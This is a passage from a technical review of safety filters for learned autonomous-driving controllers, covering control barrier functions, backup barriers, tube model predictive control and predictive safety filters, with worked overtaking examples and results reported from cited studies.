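DualShield avoids this by considering the other vehicles one at a time. Its planner generates many random control sequences and refines them step by step, using the value function to penalise sequences that enter the backward reachable set. A barrier-based correction then uses the same function to adjust the chosen command before the car carries it out. The planner is a diffusion method that uses a model of the vehicle rather than a trained network, but the correction could protect a learned controller in the same way.

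The test was a U-turn across oncoming traffic at a simulated quarter-scale junction. In each of 100 trials, other drivers gave way, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated to block it. The planners predicted that the other drivers would hold their speed.

| Planner | Completed | Collided | Time for the U-turn | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner with distance penalties | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
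| Model predictive control | 0% | 0% | – | 0.38 s |
| Sampling planner with reachability filter | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |

DualShield was the only planner that completed every U-turn, and it was almost as fast as the planner that collided in a tenth of its trials. Model predictive control avoided collisions but never completed the manoeuvre. DualShield takes 0.78 s to compute each step, which is far too slow for a vehicle that needs a new command every 0.1 s. Yang and colleagues expect to speed it up by running computations in parallel on graphics processors.

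DualShield's safety guarantee is also weaker than the results suggest. The value function looks only 1 s ahead, while aborting an overtake can take more than 5 s. The grid reaches only 8 m in each direction, or 32 m at full scale. Treating vehicles in pairs can also miss conflicts between the manoeuvres needed to avoid different vehicles. During an overtake, the ego vehicle may be able to avoid the truck by staying left or the oncoming car by moving right, but it cannot do both. DualShield handles such conflicts by allowing the correction to violate its constraints at a high penalty, so it always produces a command, but that command may be unsafe.

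### Learning the value function

A neural network can approximate the value function without a grid, which makes problems with many dimensions manageable, but the approximation loses the safety guarantee. A positive value on an accurate grid means that a safe strategy exists, while a positive output from a network may be an error. Such errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set.

Oh and colleagues compared two safety filters in robot experiments with more than 40 observed quantities, too many to use a grid. They trained a value function together with a fallback policy and built both filters from them. The first filter relied on the learned value and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot reached a known safe state, such as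 a standstill, in the simulation. It had no violations in either task over five training runs.

A learned fallback can therefore support a guarantee if the layer checks where each manoeuvre ends. These experiments used an accurate simulation and stationary obstacles. On a two-way road, stopping in the oncoming lane is not a safe end state, and the simulated manoeuvre would have to stay clear of the reachable sets of all other traffic.

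In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned a value function from real driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle, and the team added mirrored and shifted copies of the data to reach about 4.4 million samples. The function has six inputs and treats both collisions and loss of stability, such as a skid, as failures.

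The definition of this function assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, but the training method uses only the next state in the recording, and so only the disturbances that occurred. It also learns the best available response from actions the drivers tried. The result estimates safety under conditions like those in the recordings and cannot rule out a worse case.

Jiang and colleagues use the function during training as a safety cost, with a limit on the expected total, and the finished policy drives without a filter to block commands. In simulation on a slippery road, the policy passed the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs. A policy trained with a cost that considered only the current state avoided the obstacle every time, but passed it and returned to its lane in only seven runs. On a real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off,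 the policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. In this comparison, the policy avoided a single stationary obstacle more smoothly and stably. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles, other traffic and conditions outside the training data to future work.

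## Correcting unsafe commands with control barrier functions

When a simplex system rejects a command, the car may go from gentle acceleration to full braking in one step. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's command only as much as needed to keep the car safe. It usually does this with a control barrier function, which depends on the vehicle's state, is positive where the vehicle is safe, and limits how fast the vehicle may approach danger. DualShield derived its barrier from a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, but engineers can also define one directly.

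### The barrier condition

Let h be the barrier function. The safe set contains all states in which h is zero or more. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive rate constant. A large h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance.

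For following the truck in the running example, let c be the speed at which the ego vehicle closes in and a its acceleration. The truck holds its speed. A suitable barrier is

h = gap − c²/(2b) − 5 m

The middle term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to slow to the truck's speed when braking at b = 4 m/s², and 5 m is a margin. The gap shrinks at rate c and c changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −c − ca/b. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

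a ≤ b × (0.5h/c − 1)

The table applies it at a closing speed of 5 m/s.

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 21.9 m | 4.75 m/s² |
| 20 m | 11.9 m | 0.75 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.9 m | −1.25 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.9 m | −3.25 m/s² |
| 8.1 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

At 20 m the ego vehicle may still accelerate slightly, but at 10 m it must brake at 3.25 m/s² or harder. At the edge of the safe set it must brake at 4 m/s², which its brakes can deliver. A function is a valid barrier only if, in every safe state, at least one available command meets the condition.

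This guarantee holds only if the truck keeps a constant speed. The filter may let the ego vehicle settle 5 m behind the truck, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If the truck then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it after 1.6 s, even if it immediately brakes at 4 m/s². To cover a braking truck, the barrier has to compare the two vehicles' stopping distances, as RSS does. This raises the required gap at the original speeds from 8 m to 58 m.

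### The smallest correction

Suppose the learned controller proposes an acceleration a₀ and a steering command s₀. At each step the filter finds the a and s that minimise

(a − a₀)² + w(s − s₀)²

subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the actuators. In the usual vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The task is then a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve in milliseconds. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

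When the filter can change only the acceleration, it lowers any command above the safe limit to that limit. At a gap of 20 m, it reduces a command of 2 m/s² to 0.75 m/s² and leaves a command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged. When it can also change the steering, the weight w influences whether the car brakes or swerves. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) penalises a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as much as a change of about 0.32 rad/s in steering rate.

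The rate constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1 per second, the limit at 20 m rises to 5.5 m/s², and the braking required at 10 m falls to 2.5 m/s². In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (Jardali, Yin and Liu, 2026), a learned policy adjusts only this rate, while an optimiser with barrier constraints computes the driving commands. In the car-following example, every positive α protects the same safe set, so a poor choice by such a policy would affect speed and comfort more than safety, as long as the filter runs fast enough.

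### An overtaking method with a proof

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control*, apply barriers to overtaking on a two-way road. One barrier keeps the ego vehicle outside an ellipse around the vehicle it is passing. Another covers the oncoming vehicle:

h = distance − (closing speed)²/(2b)

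At the running example's 50 m/s and with b = 4 m/s², this barrier is positive only when the cars are more than about 313 m apart. The RSS distance was 195 m because that calculation includes braking by both cars. The ego vehicle can keep h from falling by braking, but only until it stops. After that, the oncoming vehicle has to brake, so the main analysis assumes that this vehicle follows the same kind of control law, with parameters known to the ego vehicle.

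At each instant the planner searches for the quickest safe trajectory to a point ahead of the overtaken vehicle (the forward plan) and the quickest safe trajectory to a point behind it (the return plan). Each trajectory has 50 steps, and the optimiser also chooses how long each step lasts, up to a maximum. The ego vehicle carries out the first command of the forward plan, and the planner then searches for both trajectories again. If no forward plan exists, the vehicle follows the return plan.

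Yuan and colleagues prove that the overtake is safe and can be completed if the forward problem is solvable at the start and the overtaken vehicle does not accelerate. They also prove that at least one of the two problems always has a solution, provided that the overtaken vehicle only speeds up or only slows down during the manoeuvre. This second proof relies on both target points moving with the overtaken vehicle. When that vehicle speeds up, the point ahead recedes, but the point behind gets closer by the same amount, so a return that was possible within the time limit remains possible.

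Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a driver who copied every change in the ego vehicle's speed could keep it in the oncoming lane indefinitely, whatever its control law. The proof also assumes that the forward problem can fail only by running out of time, and that both problems are solvable at the start. In the running example, if an oncoming car first became visible when the ego vehicle had gained 38 m and had less than 220 m of clear road, neither manoeuvre would be possible and the theorem would not apply.

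When a human is driving the oncoming vehicle, the planner assumes that it accelerates as hard as it can up to the speed limit. If finishing the pass would take longer than returning to the lane, the ego vehicle continues only while the oncoming vehicle's predicted position is beyond the end point of the pass. If returning would take longer, the ego vehicle must also abandon the pass before the oncoming vehicle threatens the return point, unless it is already cutting in ahead. Yuan and colleagues state that this preserves the guarantee in the worst case, but they support the claim with a remark rather than a separate theorem.

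They tested the method in simulation with errors of up to 0.5 m in measured positions and 10 per cent in speeds. The ego vehicle drove at up to 19.4 m/s (70 km/h). In one set of tests, the overtaken vehicle accelerated during the pass:

| Acceleration of overtaken vehicle | Completed overtakes | Smallest distance to overtaken vehicle | Smallest distance to oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 m/s² | 29 of 30 | 1.27 m | 18.3 m |
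| 3–5 m/s² | 11 of 30 | 1.24 m | 5.5 m |
| 5–7 m/s² | 0 of 30 | 1.31 m | 72.4 m |

The ego vehicle returned safely whenever it could not complete the pass. Yuan and colleagues also compared their planner with ordinary model predictive control that had distance constraints but no return manoeuvre. In a scenario where the oncoming vehicle was too fast for a safe pass, the ordinary controller was unsafe in all 30 runs and the new planner in none. Much of that difference probably comes from the ability to abort, so the comparison does little to isolate the effect of the barriers.

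The planner has no learned components, but it could guard a learned controller. Yuan and colleagues point out that safety follows from the constraints, whatever the objective. A filter could therefore keep the constraints but, instead of minimising time, minimise the change to the learned command that leaves the forward or the return problem solvable one step later. If it found no such change, the vehicle would carry out the plan for the problem that was still solvable. The induction behind the simplex architecture would then apply. The proof that the overtake can be completed would not, because a learned controller might delay in the oncoming lane, while the quickest plan never does.

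### Where the guarantee breaks

A barrier fails if the actuators cannot deliver the required command. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, note that a geometric constraint, such as a minimum distance, does not ensure that a suitable command exists. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a truck at 15 m/s, and can brake at only 2 m/s² because the road is slippery. A barrier that still uses b = 4 m/s² gives h = 2.5 m, so the state counts as safe. But the condition requires braking at 3.5 m/s², and even at full braking the ego vehicle hits the truck at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s. With b = 2 m/s² in the barrier, the filter would require a gap of at least 30 m.

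The problem is worse if the barrier h is a distance with no speed term. Many filters use a one-step condition, under which h may shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. With λ = 0.2 and steps of 0.1 s, the two cars in the running example get 5 m closer per step, and the condition permits this until they are 25 m apart. By then they are half a second from a collision, and each needs 78 m to stop.

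The filter also runs only at discrete time steps, while the proof of forward invariance assumes the condition holds continuously. Suppose the ego vehicle accelerates at the full 0.75 m/s² permitted at a gap of 20 m. If it holds this command for 0.1 s, h ends only about 2 cm below the value the continuous condition guarantees. After 1 s, h is 5.5 m instead of at least 7.2 m, and after 2 s it is negative. Faster updates and an extra margin reduce the error. Another option is to formulate the barrier in discrete time.

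In discrete time, the smallest correction can be hard to compute because the constraint may no longer be linear in the command. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) therefore tests approximate corrections on lane merging. It reports no safety violations and performance similar to ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance remained competitive even when the override did not try to find the smallest correction, so finding the smallest correction may matter less than reliably finding a safe one.

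Steering adds a delay. A steering command first changes the wheel angle, then the car's direction and only then its distance from the road edge. In Xu and Alrifaee (2026), *Beyond Safety Filtering*, the barrier for the road edge has relative degree two, which means that the command appears only in the second derivative of h. The simple condition then contains nothing for the filter to change. High-order barriers solve this by applying the condition twice. Let y be the distance to the road edge and w the speed at which the car drifts towards it. The first condition, with α = 1 per second, is w ≤ y. The function y − w then serves as a new barrier, and its condition limits the sideways acceleration towards the edge to

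y − 2w

in m/s², with y in metres and w in m/s. At 1 m from the edge with a drift of 0.5 m/s, the car may not accelerate towards the edge at all. High-order barriers still need a check that the tyres can provide the required acceleration.

Finally, two barriers can conflict. Suppose the ego vehicle is returning to its lane just ahead of the truck. The barrier for the oncoming car may require braking at 3 m/s² or harder, while the barrier for the truck behind permits at most 1 m/s², so no command satisfies both. DualShield uses a common workaround, which is to let the optimiser violate a condition at a high penalty, but safety is then no longer guaranteed.

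### Backup barrier functions

A backup barrier function avoids most of these problems by measuring whether a known recovery manoeuvre would still work. The filter simulates this backup manoeuvre from the current state and sets

h = the smaller of (the smallest safety margin along the manoeuvre) and (the margin at its end)

The backup manoeuvre must end in an invariant set, which is a set of states that the vehicle never leaves under the backup controller. If the barrier function h is zero or more, the backup command always satisfies the barrier condition. This command also respects the actuator limits and satisfies the conditions for all obstacles at once, so those conditions cannot conflict. The simulation of the backup manoeuvre also includes the delayed effect of steering.

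For the overtake, the margin could be the clear road minus the road needed to abort. When the ego vehicle has gained 20 m and has 250 m of clear road, the margin is about 60 m. If it holds its speed, the margin shrinks by about 61 m per second, because the cars approach each other and the abort needs more road. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter limits this to 30 m per second by braking at about 2 m/s². The ego vehicle would need about 310 m of clear road to hold its speed, whereas the simplex module with ten decisions a second switches at about 195 m. Gentle early braking suits following, but in the oncoming lane it prolongs the pass. Raising α to 2 per second reduces the required road to about 220 m.

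Kim and colleagues attribute much of such filters' caution to the fact that they check the backup manoeuvre rather than what the main controller would do. Once the ego vehicle has gained 45 m, with 200 m of clear road ahead, a learned controller could finish the pass safely, since that takes 150 m. A filter whose only backup is to abort would classify the state as unsafe, because aborting takes 230 m. A related method, gatekeeper, tests longer stretches of the main controller's plan, each followed by the backup. It could accept a plan that finishes the pass and then brakes in the ego vehicle's own lane. However, gatekeeper switches between the two controllers rather than computing a small correction.

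The size of the safe set depends on how good the backup manoeuvre is. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup as well. They first prove that a simple controller can keep the system inside a small base set. They then train a second controller to reach that set quickly without leaving the safe region. Finally, they train the main policy with the filter attached, using a learning algorithm that accounts for how the filter changes each command.

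Their safety theorem holds for any main policy, trained or untrained. If the backup brings the system safely from its starting state to the base set within the time horizon, then every filtered command is within the actuator limits and the system is safe at every later decision. It is also safe between decisions if the control rate is fast enough and some regularity conditions hold. Like the learned fallback that Oh and colleagues tested, the backup needs no proof of its own, because the filter simulates it first. A poor backup makes the safe set smaller, but the guarantee still holds inside it.

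In one experiment by Yun and colleagues, a simplified vehicle had to follow a wavy path at 5 m/s. The path swung 2.5 m to each side, but the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line. They trained each method ten times and tested each trained controller in 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m |
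| Explicit barrier | 100% | 1.75 m |
| Switching to a backup controller | 97.8% | 0.68 m |
| Backup barrier, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m |
| Backup barrier, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m |

The learned backup nearly halved the error of the hand-designed one without any loss of safety. The high-penalty policy was also safe in every episode, but it had no proof of safety. In a second task, a simulated drone with ten state variables had to fly a loop under a ceiling. When the team removed the filter from a policy that had trained with it, no episode was safe. Adding the filter to a policy that had trained without it made every episode safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 per cent higher than when the policy had trained with the filter. Training with the filter therefore improved performance but left the policy completely dependent on it, as happened with the motorway policies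 that trained behind a safety layer.

The theorem assumes an exact model without random disturbances, and neither task involved traffic or real hardware.

### Backup barriers in traffic

Xu and colleagues tested backup barriers in simulated traffic at a roundabout and a junction. In their backup manoeuvre, every vehicle brakes to a standstill along its own route. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route. For each pair of vehicles, the filter assigns each one a share of the permitted loss of distance between them, so that simultaneous corrections cannot add up to a collision. The team chose learned policies that crashed often and ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute each time.

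| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full backup per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition, vehicles as disks | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Earlier backup barrier, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Switching to the backup | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
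| New backup barrier | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter's optimisation problem had no solution. Using exact vehicle shapes did not prevent this, but a backup barrier had no collisions even with approximate shapes. Looking ahead to a standstill therefore mattered more than precise geometry. Switching was as safe as the backup barrier but used full braking about twenty times as often.

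The team also replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the roundabout with filtered policies. None collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. Jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was about four times as high, which made the ride less comfortable. The policies often entered ahead of vehicles that had right of way, because the filter contains no right-of-way rule.

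This guarantee would not protect an overtake among human drivers, because it assumes that every vehicle cooperates and that messages arrive without delay. Under these assumptions, an oncoming car would also stop in an emergency, so stopping in its lane could count as safe. The theorem also guarantees safety only at the sampling instants.

### Barriers learned from data

Handmade barriers often simplify vehicle shapes, which can rule out useful manoeuvres. A circle around a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide has a radius of 2.5 m. Two such cars would have to keep their centres 5 m apart, so they could never pass in adjacent 3.5 m lanes. *A Learning-Based Control Barrier Function for Car-Like Robots* (2024) shows this effect in an overtaking test with reinforcement-learning controllers. The slower vehicle moved across three times to block the faster one. A circle-based barrier prevented a collision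 each time, but the faster vehicle could not pass even after the slower one stopped blocking it.

A neural network can learn a less restrictive barrier. Xu and colleagues also mention learned barriers that scale to more than a thousand vehicles, although nobody has verified them. For the car-following barrier, one line of algebra proves that braking at b satisfies the condition in every safe state. For a learned barrier, someone would have to prove that the condition can be satisfied in every state of a set that the network itself defines. Good results on test data do not prove this, just as they do not for a learned value function.

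A statistical guarantee may cover only part of a learned filter. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and a network measures how similar the current situation is to it. Calibration on labelled examples ensures that this measure recognises such failures with a chosen probability. A second network estimates whether the system can still avoid the failure, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small. The chosen probability therefore applies to recognising a failure, not to preventing it. In Yun and colleagues' method, by contrast, an error in the learned backup shows up in simulation before the filter relies on the backup.

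Barriers can also guide training without filtering commands. Xu and Alrifaee penalise violations of the barrier condition in the reward. At a simulated junction, this gave better overall results than penalties based on distance or time to collision. Using the later backup barrier for the penalty, Xu and colleagues reduced collisions without a filter to 0.05 per km, compared with 0.86 for a time-to-collision penalty. On a road layout not seen in training, the rate rose to 0.59 per km.

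## Robust control when the vehicle model is wrong

A backup filter uses a vehicle model to predict its recovery manoeuvre, and its safety proof assumes that the real car moves exactly as the model predicts, which no car does. Suppose the fallback controller in the running example aborts the overtake after gaining 20 m, but the brakes deliver 3.6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The abort then takes 5 s instead of 4.65 s and needs 205 m of clear road instead of 190 m. If the decision module allowed for only 190 m, the ego vehicle meets the oncoming car before completing the abort.

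Robust control guarantees safety for every model error or disturbance within a stated bound, such as any loss of braking up to 10 per cent, but not beyond it. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size.

### Where model error comes from

Tyre grip matters most when the car is close to its limits. A tyre's sideways force at first grows with its slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. As the slip angle increases further, the force levels off and then falls. A simple model that extends this initial rise as a straight line predicts that more steering always produces more force. On a wet road, the tyre's peak force is lower.

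Load changes the car's response too. Passengers and luggage that add 400 kg to a 1,600 kg car reduce its deceleration from 4 to 3.2 m/s² at the same brake force. Wind can push the ego vehicle sideways when it passes the front of the truck and is no longer sheltered. Actuators add delay, and at 25 m/s a steering command that arrives 0.1 s late takes effect 2.5 m further along the road.

Robust control usually combines these errors into one disturbance w, the difference between the real car's next state and the one the model predicts. The designer states a bound on w, and the proof covers every sequence of disturbances within that bound.

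### Tube model predictive control

Tube model predictive control divides the work between a planner and a feedback controller. The planner computes a nominal plan, which is the motion of an imaginary car without disturbances. The feedback controller then corrects the real car's commands in proportion to its distance from the imaginary one. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), which applies the method to a balancing robot, gives the error between the two as

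eₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₖ + wₖ

where A and B describe the model and K is the strength of the feedback. The nominal plan does not appear in this equation, so engineers can bound the error before the drive begins.

For the ego vehicle's lateral position, suppose the feedback shrinks the error to 0.6 of itself at each step, and each step adds at most 0.08 m. Starting from zero, the worst possible errors are 0.08 m, 0.128 m and 0.157 m, and they approach

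0.08 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 m

An error of 0.2 m cannot grow, because 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.2. The real car therefore stays within 0.2 m of the nominal path, in a corridor called the tube.

The planner tightens its constraints by the width of the tube. In a 3.5 m lane, a car 2 m wide has 0.75 m of room on each side. The nominal path may use only 0.55 m of that, and the tube takes up the remaining 0.2 m.

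| Conditions | Share of error left after each step | Largest disturbance per step | Tube, each side | Room for the plan, each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.6 | 0.08 m | 0.20 m | 0.55 m |
| Wet road | 0.6 | 0.16 m | 0.40 m | 0.35 m |
| Wet road, weaker steering response | 0.8 | 0.16 m | 0.80 m | None |

Doubling the disturbance doubles the tube's width. The feedback matters as much as the disturbance, as the last row shows. If the wet road also weakens the car's response to steering, the tube is wider than the available space, and no plan can guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

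The planner must also reserve some braking and steering for the feedback controller. If the car can brake at 4 m/s² and the feedback may need 0.4 m/s² of that, the nominal plan can use only 3.6 m/s². The planned abort then needs 205 m of clear road even when the brakes work perfectly.

### Why a solvable problem stays solvable

Each nominal plan must end in a terminal set, an invariant set that the car can be kept in despite the disturbances. For the overtake, this set could be all states in the ego vehicle's own lane at a safe distance behind the truck. The safety argument is the same induction as for fail-safe trajectories, except that a disturbance may push the car off the nominal path. Because the car stays inside the tube, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one command that keeps the car in the terminal set.

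The planner always has this plan available, though it may find a better one. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls this property robust recursive feasibility. The property requires only that the first planning problem has a solution. In traffic, the constraints must also include the reachable sets of other vehicles.

A tube of fixed width is wasteful because it subtracts the full 0.2 m at every step, even though the error at the first step can be no more than 0.08 m. A growing tube starts at the car's measured position and subtracts 0.08 m at the first step, 0.128 m at the second, and so on. The argument still works because a disturbance of 0.08 m moves the old plan by 0.08, 0.048 and 0.029 m at successive points, and the margin subtracted at each point shrinks by exactly that amount when the point is one step closer.

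### A growing tube for a race car

*Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann, 2026) develops a growing tube for a car at the limit of its tyres' grip. The bound allows for an error of 2.5 per cent in the tyres' peak sideways force, and for outside forces of up to 150 N along and across the car. The allowance for lengthwise force also covers actuator delays and gear changes. The planner treats the size of the tube as an extra state variable, which grows faster when the car needs more grip.

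One test simulated a lap of the Yas Marina Circuit with the tyre parameters changed by 5 per cent and forces of 200 N applied, both outside the design bound. The planner broke its limits on acceleration and distance from the path without the tube, but stayed within both with it. In another test, the rear tyres lost half of their grip in the first corner. The car without the tube spun and did not recover, while the car with the tube had entered the corner more slowly and regained control. The tube raised the median computing time from 1.86 to 2.25 ms.

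These tests suggest the margins are cautious, but they do not extend the guarantee to a 50 per cent loss of grip. The formal result is also weaker than in the lane example, because the team calculated the tube for a simplified version of the vehicle model and the planner may exceed the limits on path and acceleration, at a penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution.

A more accurate model permits a narrower tube. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (Bongard, Jank and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the road's slope and banking to the model, because they change the load on each axle and thus its grip. In simulation, this made the car follow its trajectory more closely.

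### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter uses this kind of planner to adjust a learned controller's commands when necessary. At every step, it searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints, ends in the terminal set and begins with a command as close as possible to the learned controller's. A backup barrier filter instead tests one fixed recovery manoeuvre. *Safe continual learning in model predictive control with prescribed bounds* (2023) describes predictive safety filters as closely related to tube methods. If a predictive filter uses tightened constraints and tube feedback, its guarantee also covers disturbances within the bound.

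In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter without a tube on a 1:28-scale car, on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter planned 60 steps (0.75 s) ahead, 80 times a second. The learned controller was a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons, trained to imitate a racing planner. Its inputs were the car's state and the curvature of the next 1.5 m of track. After each episode, the planner supplied the correct commands for the states the network had visited, and the network trained again.

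In the first episode, the filter intervened repeatedly as the network steered to cut corners. By the fifth episode, it made almost no major corrections. The filter also kept the car on the track when a human driver deliberately swerved towards the wall.

The experiment shows that a predictive filter can run fast enough for a small real car and can protect it during training. It does not show robustness to a stated disturbance, because the filter's model does not include one. Tearle and colleagues also made the track limits and the terminal set soft constraints so the problem would always have a solution. The terminal set is invariant only where the curvature is constant, and they accepted the changes between track segments as harmless in practice. At full size, the track would be about 22 m wide, or more than six traffic lanes. An overtake would also need a much longer plan, since an abort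 of 4.65 s takes 372 steps at 80 steps a second.

A safe plan can also leave the car stuck. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) addresses this for learned controllers that propose several manoeuvres, each with a probability. In an overtake, the proposals could be to finish the pass or to drop back behind the truck. The filter searches for the safe trajectory that is most probable under all the proposals together, whereas most filters stay close to a single proposal, even if it has become impossible.

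Jun and Joa tested the filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible goals. In half of them, a wall blocked the side the learned controller initially preferred. A filter that followed only the most probable proposal never reached a goal in those 50 scenarios. The new filter reached a goal in 98 of the 100 scenarios when it planned 1 s ahead and in 99 when it planned 2 s ahead, without a collision. The result concerns progress towards a goal more than robustness, because the obstacles were stationary, the car drove at no more than 3 m/s, and the method has no disturbance bound.

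Robust filters need more computation because they must consider many possible disturbances. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by training a recovery policy against a second network that chooses harmful disturbances. While the system runs, the recovery policy supplies the trajectory that the filter checks against the worst case. The paper gives one numerical example. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports tests of a learned filter on a real drive-by-wire vehicle on a closed course. The exact safe set was too hard to compute, so the team judged the filter against a larger network trained on more data, and agreement between the two is useful evidence but not a proof.

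### How engineers obtain the bound

The lane guarantee depends on the 0.08 m figure, which engineers must obtain from recorded motion. For each recorded step, they enter the measured state and command into the model and compare its prediction with the next measured state. In a conformance test, the model passes if its predicted set, including the disturbance, contains every recorded state. If a state lies outside the set, the engineers must widen the bound or improve the model.

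A model that passes may still have too small an error bound. Suppose 10,000 independent steps contain no error above 0.08 m. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of larger errors could be as high as 0.03 per cent. A 12 s overtake at ten steps a second has 120 steps, so up to 3.5 per cent of overtakes could include an error outside the bound. Few of these would end in a crash, because the car is seldom at the edge of its tube, but the guarantee would not cover them. In practice, steps are not independent, because a gust or a wet patch affects many in a row.

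A finite set of recordings cannot rule out an error larger than any it contains, unless physics sets a limit, so a bound learned from data is probabilistic. Conformal prediction makes the probability explicit. With 999 recorded errors and a target of 99 per cent, the method takes the 990th smallest error as the bound. A new error then lies within the bound with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This guarantee requires the new error and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Recordings from dry roads do not meet this condition for a drive in the rain.

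*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with reachable sets to check a learned controller over a fixed number of steps. Allowing a 1 per cent chance of failure at each of 120 steps would add up to a bound of 120 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The method therefore scores each recorded trajectory by its largest weighted error and sets one bound for the whole trajectory. In seven control tasks, including lane following, the resulting controllers had stronger provable guarantees than those produced by the methods used for comparison.

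### Shielding with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. A safety layer can therefore be more cautious in unfamiliar states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this uncertainty in a version of the simplex architecture that learns the system's motion during training.

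Their shield, like the second filter of Oh and colleagues, simulates the learned command followed by a backup manoeuvre, but it represents each predicted state as an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield accepts the command only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one also lies in an invariant set.

The theorem's bound on the failure probability of a manoeuvre is the sum of the probabilities permitted at each step. Most of the experiments permit 0.00001 per step, so the 120 steps of an overtake give a total of 0.0012, or up to one failure in about 830 overtakes. Reducing this to one in a million requires about 0.000000008 per step. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ellipsoids need to be only about a third wider. This stricter guarantee relies on the distribution being correct for extremely rare errors, about which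 there is almost no data.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, including two simple road tasks with a speed limit. After training, the shielded controller was safe in every evaluated run, while the theorem guaranteed between 90 and 99 per cent, depending on the task. On the simpler road task, a common method that penalises violations earned almost the same reward (22.9 compared with 23.0) but was never safe.

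The shield allowed violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its own errors well. The guarantee also assumes that engineers already have a backup controller, an invariant set for it and a known range of disturbances. In the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 observed quantities, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot was safe but the learned controller never controlled it. In an overtake, a similarly small invariant set could prevent the ego vehicle from ever pulling out.

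### Robust stability of a loop with a neural network

In tube control, engineers design the feedback and can calculate how quickly it reduces errors. If a neural network steers the vehicle, they have to prove that the network reduces errors. A control loop is asymptotically stable if small errors stay small and eventually disappear. Engineers usually prove this by finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of the error that decreases at every step.

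The difficulty lies in the network's activation functions, the curves that each neuron applies to its input. For the common function tanh, the output w always lies between zero and the input v, so

w(v − w) ≥ 0

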